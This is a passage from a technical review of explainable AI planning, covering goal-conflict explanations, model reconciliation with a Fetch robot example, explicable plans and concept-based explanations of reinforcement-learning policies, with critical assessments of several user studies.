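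A set of n goals has 2ⁿ subsets, and a great many of them can be minimal conflicts. If someone has 19 errands of equal length and time for only nine, every group of ten is a minimal conflict, because any nine can be done. There are 92,378 such groups. Real tasks usually have more structure. Fouilhé and colleagues designed one with 19 goals that has 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, which is still far too many to read.

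Finding conflicts between goals also takes a lot of computation. One method that Eifler and colleagues describe starts with all the goals and uses a planner to check whether they are solvable together. If they aren't, it removes one goal at a time and tests again. In the worst case, the number of planner runs grows exponentially with the number of goals. A specific question makes the search easier because the software can treat the goals in the question as mandatory and look for conflicts only among the rest.

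The person's current plan narrows the answer further. If the plan achieves the goals T and the question is why it doesn't achieve Q, then the relevant answers are

{U \ Q : U is a minimal conflict and U ⊆ Q ∪ T}

with any set left out if it contains a smaller one. In words, the software ignores every conflict that involves a goal the plan has already given up, and it reports only what the person would have to sacrifice. For a parent whose plan includes the shopping and the match, the question about cooking leaves {match}. If several answers remain, each is a valid reason, and the system can choose the shortest or use a ranking of the person's goals. Shortness is the easier rule to apply, but it may favour a conflict with the one goal the person would never give up.

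For larger tasks, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, consider only plans that stay close to what a learned policy would do. This scales much further, but it can produce conflicts that don't exist in the full task, because the plans they exclude may avoid the conflict. An accurate answer is therefore that achieving one goal means either giving up another or departing further from the policy.

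### Do these explanations help?

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people plan better with goal-conflict explanations than without them. A smaller earlier study, *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), had suggested that they do. The new study recruited 100 participants online for each of three domains and gave explanations to 50 of them. Participants chose which goals to enforce, received a plan, and could repeat this for up to 30 minutes. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants received £5 plus up to £2.50 depending on their score. Only the group with explanations could ask why a plan missed a goal or why there was no plan.

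| Domain | Goals and preferences | Minimal conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon (family errands) | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Transport (packages and fuel) | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes on |
| Rovers (data collection on Mars) | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

The group with explanations had the higher average score in all three domains, but in Rovers the group without them had nearly caught up by the end. Experience with the tool mattered in Rovers, where the gap was wider among people who had already taken part in another domain, though it was rarely significant with so few participants. On average, people rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness.

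This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating because the score depends on understanding the trade-offs. But the researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, and they couldn't apply the same filter to the group that couldn't ask questions. The remaining people in the explanation group may therefore have been more motivated. The result describes people who use the explanations, and merely offering them could help less. Fouilhé and colleagues relied on this result when they gave explanations to all 131 participants in their own study, which compared two ways of wording them.

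When the researchers asked the group without explanations what they would have liked, 16% of the answers described conflicts between goals, and 14% concerned the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came. A list of conflicts answers the first kind of question. The questions about rules suggest that some participants didn't fully share the planner's model, which a list of conflicts can't fix.

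### When no plan exists

If a single goal is impossible, the minimal conflict is just that goal, which explains nothing. Fox and colleagues point out that a better explanation is hard to give, because a planner shows that no plan exists by ruling out every possibility. Chakraborti and colleagues describe three approaches. To illustrate them, suppose the person forbids the Fetch robot's tuck action, so that the robot can no longer bring the block to location 2.

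An excuse is a change to the task that would make it solvable. If Fetch's hand had been tucked from the start, the robot could pick up the block, crouch, move and put it down. Many changes would work, but some are useless, such as having the block already at location 2. Researchers can therefore assign a penalty to each change and look for one with a low penalty.

An abstraction is a simpler version of the task that is still unsolvable. If we leave out the gripper and the torso, Fetch still has to move, moving still requires a tucked hand, and nothing tucks the hand. Dropping preconditions can't make a task harder, so if the simpler version has no solution, neither does the full one.

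A certificate is a proof that a computer can check. One form describes a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of, so no plan can reach the goal. For Fetch, this could be all the states in which the hand is untucked and neither the robot nor the block is at location 2. The robot stays in this set if it picks up the block or crouches, and it can't move or put the block down. In larger tasks such descriptions become complicated, so certificates mainly help specialists with debugging.

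Hybrid systems add a difficulty because planning for them is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. When a planner finds nothing, the task may be impossible or the search may have missed a plan, so without a proof that no plan exists, the only accurate report is that the planner found none. Sarwar uses bounded reachability analysis to prove that the system can't reach the goal within a fixed bound. To explain the failure, Sarwar looks for waypoints that every route to the goal must pass and tests whether the system can reach them. Another of Sarwar's methods looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of numerical constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were dropped. This is the same idea as a minimal conflict between goals, applied to quantities such as speed or water level.

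## What if the person and the planner hold different models of the task?

Comparing plans doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the rules of the task, because they will judge every plan by the wrong rules and may find a second plan as odd as the first.

In 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a method called model reconciliation for such cases. It distinguishes the model the planner uses, Mᴿ (R for robot), from the model the person believes it uses, Mᴴ (H for human). To explain a plan, the software looks for corrections to Mᴴ that make the plan sensible in that model too. Krarup and colleagues regard their own method as a special case in which the planner's model changes instead, and only while the software answers the question.

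### Two models of the Fetch robot

In the example by Chakraborti and colleagues, a newcomer to Fetch is unaware of three facts about the robot:

- **A:** move requires a tucked hand.
- **B:** move requires a lowered torso.
- **C:** tuck lowers the torso as well as tucking the hand.

The newcomer therefore expects the plan pick-up, move, put-down. The robot's plan is pick-up, tuck, move, put-down. This plan also works in the newcomer's model, but the tuck looks like a wasted step.

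Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan π\* is optimal in its own model, so C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ) = 4. In the newcomer's model it also costs 4, but C\*(Mᴴ) = 3. The model reconciliation problem is to find a set of edits E such that

M′ = Mᴴ + E and C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′)

The robot's plan must be optimal in the person's corrected model. An edit can change a precondition, an effect, a cost, part of the initial state or part of the goal. Each edit must also bring Mᴴ closer to Mᴿ. Otherwise, the planner could give explanations that its own model contradicts.

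Edit A is enough for Fetch. Once the newcomer knows that move requires a tucked hand, the shortest plans they can find have four steps, and the robot's plan is one of them.

### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements for an explanation. It is complete if it satisfies the equation above and concise if it has few edits. It is monotonic if it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later, and computable if the planner can find it in reasonable time. These requirements conflict, and the researchers compare four kinds of explanation that meet them to different degrees.

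| Explanation | Contents | For Fetch | Complete | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference | Every difference between the models | A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Plan-only difference | Differences in the actions of the plan | A, B, C | Not always | Not always |
| Minimally complete | Fewest edits that make the plan optimal | A | Yes | Not always |
| Minimally monotonic | Fewest edits that make the plan optimal and keep it so | A and C, or B and C | Yes | Yes |

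Software can produce the full difference and the plan-only difference by comparing the two models. The plan-only difference can contain unnecessary edits and still miss an important one. Suppose the newcomer also believes that Fetch can throw the block to location 2. Throwing isn't part of the robot's plan, so the plan-only difference doesn't correct this belief, and the newcomer still thinks the robot should pick up the block and throw it.

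The minimally complete explanation has a different weakness. It can stop working when the person learns another true fact. Suppose the newcomer has accepted A and then reads in the manual that the robot must lower its torso before it moves, which is B. Because they don't know that tuck lowers the torso, the robot's plan now fails at move in their model, even though it is a good plan. The shortest plan in their model has five steps because it needs both tuck and crouch.

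Three differences allow eight combinations of corrections, so it is possible to check them all by hand:

| What the person knows | Shortest plan in their model | The robot's plan in their model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 steps | One step too long |
| A | 4 steps | Optimal |
| B | 4 steps | Fails at move |
| C | 3 steps | One step too long |
| A, B | 5 steps | Fails at move |
| A, C | 4 steps | Optimal |
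| B, C | 4 steps | Optimal, tied with a plan that uses crouch |
| A, B, C | 4 steps | Optimal |

An explanation is monotonic if the plan is optimal with its edits and stays optimal whichever other edits are added. A alone is not monotonic because adding B makes the plan fail. The two smallest monotonic explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}.

Chakraborti and colleagues give B with C as their example, but the definition is flawed because it allows ties. A newcomer who knows B and C but not A will accept the robot's plan while believing that crouching would have worked just as well. If they later steer the robot themselves, they may lower the torso, leave the arm out and tip it over, the accident the example is about. A with C is just as short and avoids this misunderstanding, but the definition doesn't rank it higher.

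### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software searches through models in much the same way that a planner searches through states:

1. It starts with the person's model and checks whether the robot's plan is optimal there. This means running a planner to find the best plan in that model.
2. If the plan isn't optimal, it creates a new model for each single edit that brings the person's model closer to the planner's.
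3. It checks these models in the same way, always continuing with those that have the fewest edits.
4. It stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal.

For Fetch, the check fails with no edits, and of the three models with one edit, only the one with A passes. The search checks smaller sets of edits first, so the first set that passes is a shortest explanation. To save time, it prioritizes edits that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best, because other edits don't change the cost of either plan.

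The search for a minimally monotonic explanation goes the other way, starting with the planner's model and working out which corrections it can leave out. For Fetch, the plan fails if the search leaves out C, so it doesn't need to check any larger set of omissions that includes C. It can leave out A or B, but not both, because the plan would then be one step too long.

If the two models differ in n places, there are 2ⁿ possible models, and checking each one requires solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues compared the length of minimally complete explanations with the full list of differences on three standard benchmarks. They simulated the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. With ten differences, the explanations had two or three edits in BlocksWorld, a domain about stacking blocks, and one or two in Rover, so they were about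 a fifth as long as the full list. In Logistics, the models differed in five places and the explanations had four or five edits, so they were almost as long as the full list.

Search times grew steeply with the number of differences between the two models. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search took 18 seconds for three differences, 109 for five, 600 for seven and 6,850 (nearly two hours) for ten. An easier problem took only 48 seconds with ten differences. A faster version replaced the check for optimality with simpler tests, such as whether the plan works in the edited model and whether each of its actions contributes to a later one. On two Logistics problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but it returned three edits where a complete explanation needed five.

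A later algorithm by Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, is often much faster. They write both models as logical statements and look for the smallest set of statements that, when added to the person's, proves that no shorter plan reaches the goal. Whenever a candidate explanation fails, the algorithm finds a group of statements, at least one of which must appear in every explanation. The next candidate must include a statement from every group found so far. The same mathematical relationship links conflicts between goals to their corrections.

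They tested the algorithm on twelve planning problems. When they deleted several preconditions and effects from every action in the person's model, the 2017 search failed to finish any of the twelve within 25 minutes, while the new algorithm took between 0.2 and 137 seconds. But on one BlocksWorld problem with fewer deletions, the new algorithm took 125 seconds and the 2017 search took 9.5. No algorithm is likely to be fast in every case, because even deciding whether an explanation with at most k edits exists belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones.

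### Do people explain and understand plans this way?

In 2018 Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation with people, using simulated search-and-rescue missions. A robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander outside follows its progress on a map from before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some passages and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's and the commander's models differ only in their initial state.

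In one experiment, participants played the robot. They saw the real map, the commander's outdated map and a route, and they had to correct the outdated map to show that the route worked and was the best one. Twelve people received only this instruction, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

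The instructions account for much of this result. Participants explained by editing a map, so they could hardly avoid explaining through differences between models, and the ten who gave minimal explanations had been asked for them. The experiment shows that people can find such explanations on small maps. But more participants agreed that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the route with that of a specific alternative, which map corrections alone don't do.

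In another experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 each time they asked for an explanation. Each request gave them the full difference, the plan-only difference or a minimally complete explanation at random. After an explanation, they judged correctly in a large majority of cases, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

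These scores include only people who had asked for an explanation, and the study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. Most participants also said their trust in the robot had grown, but the robot never proposed a route that would fail, so the study did not test this trust.

### Explaining a plan or choosing a more expected one

A planner can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan the person already expects. Researchers call this an explicable plan. It must work in the planner's model, and its cost in the person's model must be close to the lowest possible there:

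C(π, Mᴴ) ≈ C\*(Mᴴ)

Sometimes no working plan matches what the person expects. The newcomer expects Fetch to deliver the block in three steps, but every plan that works includes a tuck, which looks unnecessary in the newcomer's model. Without an explanation, even the robot's best plan will seem one step too long.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their algorithm, MEGA, chooses a plan π and a set of edits E together, such that π works in the planner's model and is optimal in the person's corrected model. Among these combinations it picks the one with the lowest value of

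|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C\*(Mᴿ))

Here |E| is the number of edits, the part in brackets is the plan's extra cost to the robot, and α sets how much that cost matters. With α = 0, only the length of the explanation counts. If α is large, the robot sticks to its own best plan and explains as much as necessary.

They demonstrate this with a Fetch robot in a damaged building. The route its supervisor expects is blocked. The best remaining route leads through a collapsed wall, and explaining it takes three edits, one for the blocked passage and two for the new openings. The robot could instead clear some rubble and take a route closer to the one the supervisor expects, which requires only the edit for the blocked passage. If clearing the rubble adds d to the plan's cost, the robot should clear it when α × d is less than 2, the number of edits this saves.

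The experiment with 27 commanders included all three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Average number of edits | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

If these averages described a single task, MEGA would choose the explicable plan for α below about 0.13, the robot's best plan for α above 0.5, and the balanced plan in between. Explicable plans had almost three times the cost of the robot's best plans. They reduced requests for explanations, but people still asked for one about a third of the time, even though the route was the best one on their map. The researchers thought this was partly because the scoring rewarded caution and partly because people can't always see which route is best. The balanced plans didn't reduce requests, because they still looked suboptimal before the explanation.

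The formula includes only the plan's cost to the robot and the length of the explanation, not how hard the plan is for the person to understand. It also treats each plan separately. An explicable plan leaves the person's mistaken beliefs in place, so over many missions a single explanation may take less effort than repeated detours. The algorithm can also be slow. With ten differences between the models, one benchmark problem took about an hour and a half, although a single search covers every value of α.

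### When the planner doesn't know what the person believes

All these methods compare the planner's model with the person's, so the planner needs to know what the person believes. The 2017 paper already noted that in practice a planner would have to learn this. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists knowledge of the person's beliefs as one of three common assumptions, along with a correct planner's model and models without probabilities. Its method represents the person's beliefs with probabilities but keeps the planner's model certain.

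In the Fetch example, suppose the planner takes the person for a newcomer, but they already know that the torso has to be down (B). Edit A, the right explanation for a newcomer, then leaves them with both A and B, the combination in which the robot's plan fails. The longer explanation, A with C, works whether or not the person already knows B. A monotonic explanation therefore also works when the planner is unsure which of the differences the person already knows.

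Fetch could also ask, "Do you know that I have to lower my torso before driving?" If the answer is no, A is enough, and if it is yes, C is enough, so asking saves one edit. But the effort grows with the number of possible models. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) notes that a system working with a set of possible models must either ask a great many questions or provide enough information to cover them all. The paper instead proposes learning a stand-in for the person's model that predicts what effect an explanation will have, without reconstructing the person's beliefs.

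People may also hold a correct but less detailed model. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats the person's model as an unknown simplification of the planner's. Its algorithm searches the possible simplifications for a small explanation. One way to simplify the Fetch task is to remove the facts "hand tucked" and "crouched" from every action. An explanation then restores a fact wherever it occurred. Restoring "hand tucked" is enough to justify the robot's plan. If the person later learns about "crouched", they learn B and C together, so the combination that broke the earlier explanation can't arise. The method works only when the person's model leaves things out. It doesn't cover someone who believes that Fetch can throw the block, because that belief adds something to the model.

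### Listeners who are not perfect planners

The definition of a complete explanation assumes that a person given the right corrections can work out that no other plan is better. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not perfectly rational in this way. The commanders who asked for explanations of routes that were already the best on their map are an example.

One remedy is to address only the foils the person raises. The explanation then needs just enough edits to the person's model to make the plan at least as good as each foil. If the newcomer asks only why Fetch doesn't drive off at once, the answer can leave out the fact that it can't throw. The person may then raise further foils, so one long explanation can become several short ones.

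Spreading an explanation over the course of the plan can also help. The newcomer expects Fetch to start with the pick-up, so the robot can wait until just before the tuck to explain anything. Timing matters because later information can make earlier steps look wrong. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) developed three ways to split an explanation. The strictest keeps all the steps so far consistent with what the person expects, another does this only for the next step, and the third accepts any plan that is optimal in the person's model.

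The researchers tested these methods with online participants who supervised a simulated Mars rover without being told that its storage was limited or that its camera needed calibrating. The participants had to review 30 actions and flag questionable ones while solving spatial puzzles. Two of the 30 actions were random insertions.

| Explanation | Share of actions judged correctly | Average number of actions flagged |
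|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete, given at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| Minimally complete, split at random | 75% | 8.8 |
| Split by the three new methods | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Participants also reported a lower workload with the new methods. Splitting the explanation at random did worse than giving it all at the start, so the benefit came from choosing what to say at each step, not just from saying less at a time. The researchers recruited 150 people but excluded those who failed to identify the inserted actions, which left 94. The study therefore shows that well-timed explanations reduce false alarms among attentive people, but not whether they help people notice a wrong action.

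### When the planner's plan or model is flawed

Model reconciliation also assumes that the planner's plan is optimal, which planners for hybrid systems and large tasks often can't guarantee. Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

If the plan isn't optimal, the method can produce a misleading explanation from true statements. Suppose a planner has Fetch both tuck and crouch, giving a plan of five steps when four would do. Edits A and B make this plan optimal in the newcomer's model, because the newcomer doesn't know that tuck already lowers the torso. No smaller set of edits does so, so the search for a minimally complete explanation would return exactly A and B, and the newcomer would wrongly conclude that the plan was the best one. Telling them C as well would show that the plan has an unnecessary step. The software therefore has to check that a plan is optimal before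 explaining it as the best.

The planner's model may also be wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues state that they assume it is correct and complete. If it isn't, reconciliation passes the planner's mistakes on to the person. Robots that rely on cameras face this problem in practice, because they can overlook a cup or mistake a closed door for an open one.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people correct the robot too. It runs on a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. Unlike earlier systems, it doesn't store a model of the person. According to the paper, *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) had already shown how a robot could infer that model through a dialogue with fixed rules. The new system uses a language model to find the mismatch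 from the person's question.

If a user asks, "Why can't you pour into the green mug?", they presumably believe that the robot knows about the mug, can see it and is able to pour. The software checks these beliefs in turn:

1. It looks for the mug in the robot's database of known objects.
2. It checks whether the robot could in fact carry out the action now, in which case there is nothing to explain.
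3. It checks whether the robot has located such a mug in the current scene.
4. It looks for a missing precondition. For example, the robot may not have registered that it is holding a bottle. If it finds no entry for the action at all, it explains that the robot hasn't learned to do it.

The user can disagree with the robot's explanation. For example, if the robot says it can't open the microwave because the door is already open, the user can reply that the door is closed, and the software changes the robot's model. If the robot has missed an object, a vision model can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

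Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained all the cases in which the robot hadn't located an object, and 79% of those with a missing precondition. Its suggestions for recovering from a missed object were right 78% of the time. A vision model that received the camera image but none of the robot's internal models did considerably worse on all three tests. Many of the errors came from the names in the robot's database. For example, a kitchen cabinet was labeled with its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of these names raised accuracy on missing preconditions from 79% to 92%, so the method depends on a shared vocabulary.

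The researchers have not yet run a user study. The system explains why a single action is possible or impossible, but they leave explanations of why a whole plan is optimal to future work. It also finds a misunderstanding only if it leads the person to ask a question. For example, someone who believes that Fetch only needs to crouch to drive safely has no reason to ask about the arm until the robot falls over.

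## How can a learned policy that nobody can read be explained in a person's own terms?

The methods for answering foils, finding goal conflicts and reconciling models all work on a symbolic model that someone has written. A neural network that learned to act by trial and error (reinforcement learning) doesn't come with one. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to explain such a network. A person names some concepts and proposes a foil, and the software experiments until it has learned the one rule that explains why the foil is worse. The group later built on this prototype when it argued for symbols as a shared language.

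### A symbolic model of a small region

The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game full of ladders, ropes and monsters. The player starts on the top platform and must reach a key. The agent's plan goes down to the lowest floor, jumps over a skull and continues to the key, with a total cost of 20. Someone might suggest that the player keep moving left instead of jumping, or that it attack the skull (a move added for this example). The agent can try both ideas in a simulator. Moving left fails, and attacking has a much higher cost than jumping. But the simulator stores the game as numbers in the console's memory, so the person can't see why.

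To find one, the method needs three inputs:

- **A source of experience.** This can be a simulator or a learned model of the task, as long as the software can try an action in a state and see the result.
- **Concepts.** For each one, engineers train a classifier on examples of states where the concept does and doesn't hold.
- **A foil.** The software runs it to see whether it fails or only costs more. If the foil is as good as the plan, the agent could simply adopt it.

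The software then learns part of a symbolic model that is accurate near the plan and the foil. As before, let g(s) be the set of concepts that hold in state s. Let T(s, a) be the state that action a leads to, with a special value for failure, and let c(s, a) be the action's cost. A symbolic model is a local symbolic approximation for a region of states if every action a has a symbolic counterpart â such that, for every state s in the region,

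â(g(s)) = g(T(s, a)) and ĉ(g(s), a) = c(s, a)

Describing a state and then applying the symbolic action gives the same result as taking the real action and then describing the outcome. An action that fails in the task must also fail in the symbolic model, and the costs must match. The symbolic goal consists of the concepts that all goal states in the region share. If the region covers every state that the plan and the foil pass through, the symbolic model matches the task on which of the two works and which costs less.

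Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any finite region and finite set of actions. The proof gives every state its own concept, which would be useless to a person. A model that uses only the person's own concepts may not exist, because those concepts may not distinguish every pair of states that matters, as with Fetch's light and heavy blocks.

### Finding the missing precondition

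The software doesn't need the whole approximation to explain a failure. One precondition that was missing when the foil failed is enough, which also fits Miller's finding that people want only one or two causes. The search works like this:

1. Run the foil until an action fails, and list the concepts that are absent at that point.
2. Take random walks from states in the plan or the foil, and try the same action along the way.
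3. Whenever the action works, cross off every listed concept that is absent there, because an action can't work without its precondition.
4. When the sampling budget runs out, give a remaining concept as the explanation.

Suppose three concepts are absent when the player walks into the skull: "no skull on the left", "on the top platform" and "holding the key". The software then samples two states in which moving left works. The player is on the top platform in one, and on the lowest floor after jumping over the skull in the other.

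| Concept | Move left fails | Works on the top platform | Works past the skull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | Absent | Present | Present | Remains |
| On the top platform | Absent | Present | Absent | Crossed off |
| Holding the key | Absent | Absent | Absent | Crossed off |

The player can move left only if there is no skull on the left. If the list becomes empty, the software reports that the vocabulary is missing a concept, but it detects the gap only if it samples enough states. If the vocabulary lacked the skull concept and the software had sampled only the first successful state, "on the top platform" would stay on the list, and the software would wrongly explain that the player can move left only from that platform.

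The software looks only for facts that must be true for an action to work, so it can't use the concept "skull on the left" to express that the skull must not be there. The researchers therefore added the negation of every concept to the list. Alternatives are harder to handle. If an action works on either a ladder or a rope, each of these concepts is absent from some states where the action succeeds, so the search rules out both. Adding "on a ladder or on a rope" as a concept of its own solves this. Software can build these combinations without asking the person for more input, but ten concepts and their negations give 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible "or" statements. The experiments used only the concepts and their negations.

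### Explaining a higher cost

The attack on the skull succeeds, so no precondition is missing, and the software has to explain the cost instead. It uses an abstract cost function, which gives the lowest cost of an action in any state where certain concepts hold:

c_abs(K, a) = min { ĉ(s, a) : K ⊆ s }

Here K is a set of concepts and s is a state of the symbolic model. The function gives a minimum cost for an action. In the example, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, which is more than the cost of the whole plan.

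When no single step costs that much, the software adds up the minimum costs of the steps. The researchers tested this on a variant of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Pushing a box from a pink cell costs 10, and every other action costs 1. Suppose the plan costs 15, and the foil has eight ordinary steps and two pushes from pink cells. For each step, the software looks for the concept that guarantees the highest minimum cost. For a push, "wall on the left" guarantees only 1, because some of the sampled pushes next to a wall cost 1, while "on a pink cell" guarantees 10. The foil therefore costs at least 8 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 28, which is more than 15, so the explanation is complete.

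If one concept per step had not been enough, the software would have tried pairs, then larger sets. A larger set of concepts describes fewer states, so the guaranteed cost can only stay the same or rise. Longer explanations are more exact but harder to take in, so the search starts with single concepts.

These guarantees come from samples. The lowest sampled cost can be higher than the true minimum but never lower, so any error makes the foil look worse than it is. If the random walks missed a way to push from a pink cell at a cost below 10, the claim "at least 10" would be false.

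### How sure can the software be?

Crossing off concepts works only if the classifiers make no mistakes. If a classifier misses its concept in 1% of the states where the concept holds, the chance of at least one miss over 100 such states is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a single miss is enough to eliminate the true precondition. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this happen with their less accurate classifiers, so they gave each concept a probability of being a precondition and dropped it only when that probability fell below 0.01.

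The probability changes each time the action works. Let p be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and let q be the share of all states in which it holds. If it is a precondition, it must be present whenever the action works. If it isn't, it is present by coincidence with probability q. Leaving out classifier errors, Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a success with the concept present:

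p′ = p / (p + q × (1 − p))

Starting from p = 0.5, the probability for a concept that holds in 20% of states rises to 0.83 after one success and 0.96 after two. It barely changes for a concept that holds in almost every state. The rarest concept in the Montezuma tests held in 0.05% of the sampled states, so its negation held in 99.95%. For that negation, one success raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.5001, and 100 successes raise it only to about 0.51.

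The software had low confidence in some correct answers because the missing preconditions on the first screen were all negations, such as "not on the rope" and "no skull on the left". These are true nearly all the time, so seeing them when an action works is weak evidence. For one of these foils, the software's confidence was only 0.511, but it chose the right concept because it had ruled out every other concept after about 100 samples. On another screen, where the player had to wait until the space below a crab was clear, the confidence was 0.86.

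The researchers suggest showing people only explanations whose confidence exceeds a threshold, to avoid misleading them. With a threshold of 0.6, the software would have withheld the correct answer about the first screen. A low score can mean that the concept is probably wrong or that the random walks produced little evidence either way. More informative evidence would come from states where the common concept is absent and everything else is as usual. For the Fetch robot, this would mean untucking the arm, changing nothing else, and trying to drive. Random walks seldom reach such states because the concept is common.

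Costs work the same way, with q replaced by the share of all uses of the action that cost at least the stated amount. High-cost pushes were rare in the Sokoban samples, and the average confidence was above 0.99. The formulas also assume that concepts irrelevant to an action are as frequent where it works as elsewhere. This was nearly true on one Sokoban variant, with differences of at most 0.018. The experiments treated the concepts as independent, although the researchers acknowledge that many were correlated. If two concepts always occur together, sampling cannot show which one matters.

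Even a confident explanation describes the task more than the network. It shows that the foil fails or has a higher cost in the agent's simulator, but the software never looks inside the policy. Suppose a learned policy keeps Fetch's arm tucked because training also rewarded it for saving electricity. The explanation would still be that driving requires a tucked arm, which is true and justifies the action but isn't why the network chose it. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly over its own model. When it doesn't, they offer the method only as a way to explain why one plan is better than another, and such an explanation can mislead someone who wants to know what the policy will do next.

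### Tests with games and students

The researchers tried the method on four failing foils from Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban. In one variant, the player has to step on a switch before pushing the box, or each push has a higher cost. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers came up with ten concepts per screen themselves. For Sokoban, they asked students who had played the game to name relevant concepts, and used 18 for one variant and 32 for another. The classifiers had an average accuracy above 99% in every game. The search found the expected precondition or cost rule each time.

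That result is good, but the tests were easy. Both games are deterministic, so each action always has the same effect, and the researchers chose the foils and knew the right answers in advance. The high accuracy reflects how simple the images are, but the Montezuma classifiers still needed about 600 positive examples per concept, which scripts collected automatically. On a real robot, people might have to label such examples by hand. For tasks with random outcomes, the researchers propose running the foil several times and explaining its worst or most likely outcome, but they didn't test this.

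They also ran two kinds of user study, with 100 students in total. In one, participants saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the explanation they found more useful. For a failed foil, the alternative explanation named the action that failed and showed the state. For a costly foil, it listed the exact cost of each step.

| | Preferred the concept-based explanation | Average completeness rating (out of 5) |
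|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 19 of 20 | 3.47 |
| Higher cost | 16 of 20 | 3.21 |

The preference for preconditions is clear. The result for costs is less certain, because the paper's appendix says 14 of 20 people preferred the concepts, not 16. If people chose at random, 16 or more would prefer the concepts about 0.6% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The modest ratings suggest that people wanted more than one rule. Some asked which actions would have been possible in the state where the foil failed.

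The other study compared concepts with saliency maps. Participants had to solve the version of Sokoban in which pushing works only when the switch is on, but nobody told them about the switch. Whenever they tried to push before turning it on, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read the missing precondition, while the other saw an image highlighting the areas a trained agent would focus on, including the switch.

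| | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

People with concept-based explanations finished in a third of the time the saliency group took. The difference in steps was proportionally smaller, so the saliency group probably spent much of the extra time working out what the picture meant. Both differences were statistically significant, though the saliency group's times varied widely.

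The comparison favours words because "Pushing requires the switch to be on" nearly solves the puzzle, while a highlighted switch is only a hint. The study shows that a stated rule teaches the rules of a game faster than a picture does, which supports the group's argument about explicit knowledge. But it didn't test whether anyone understood the agent's decisions better, and no group played without explanations. The researchers also discarded 12 of 60 responses because the participants hadn't confirmed that they had looked at the explanation, so the results describe only students who pay attention.

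### Are saliency maps a fair rival?

Saliency maps are among the most widely used explanations for learned policies. The version in the Sokoban study makes small changes to parts of the image and records how much the network's output changes. This method needs no vocabulary, and its results depend on the network itself, not only on the rules of the task. But the map only shows where the network is sensitive, and the person has to work out what that means.

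A larger study suggests that people often can't identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts with the help of energy pills, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

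| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Text naming its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

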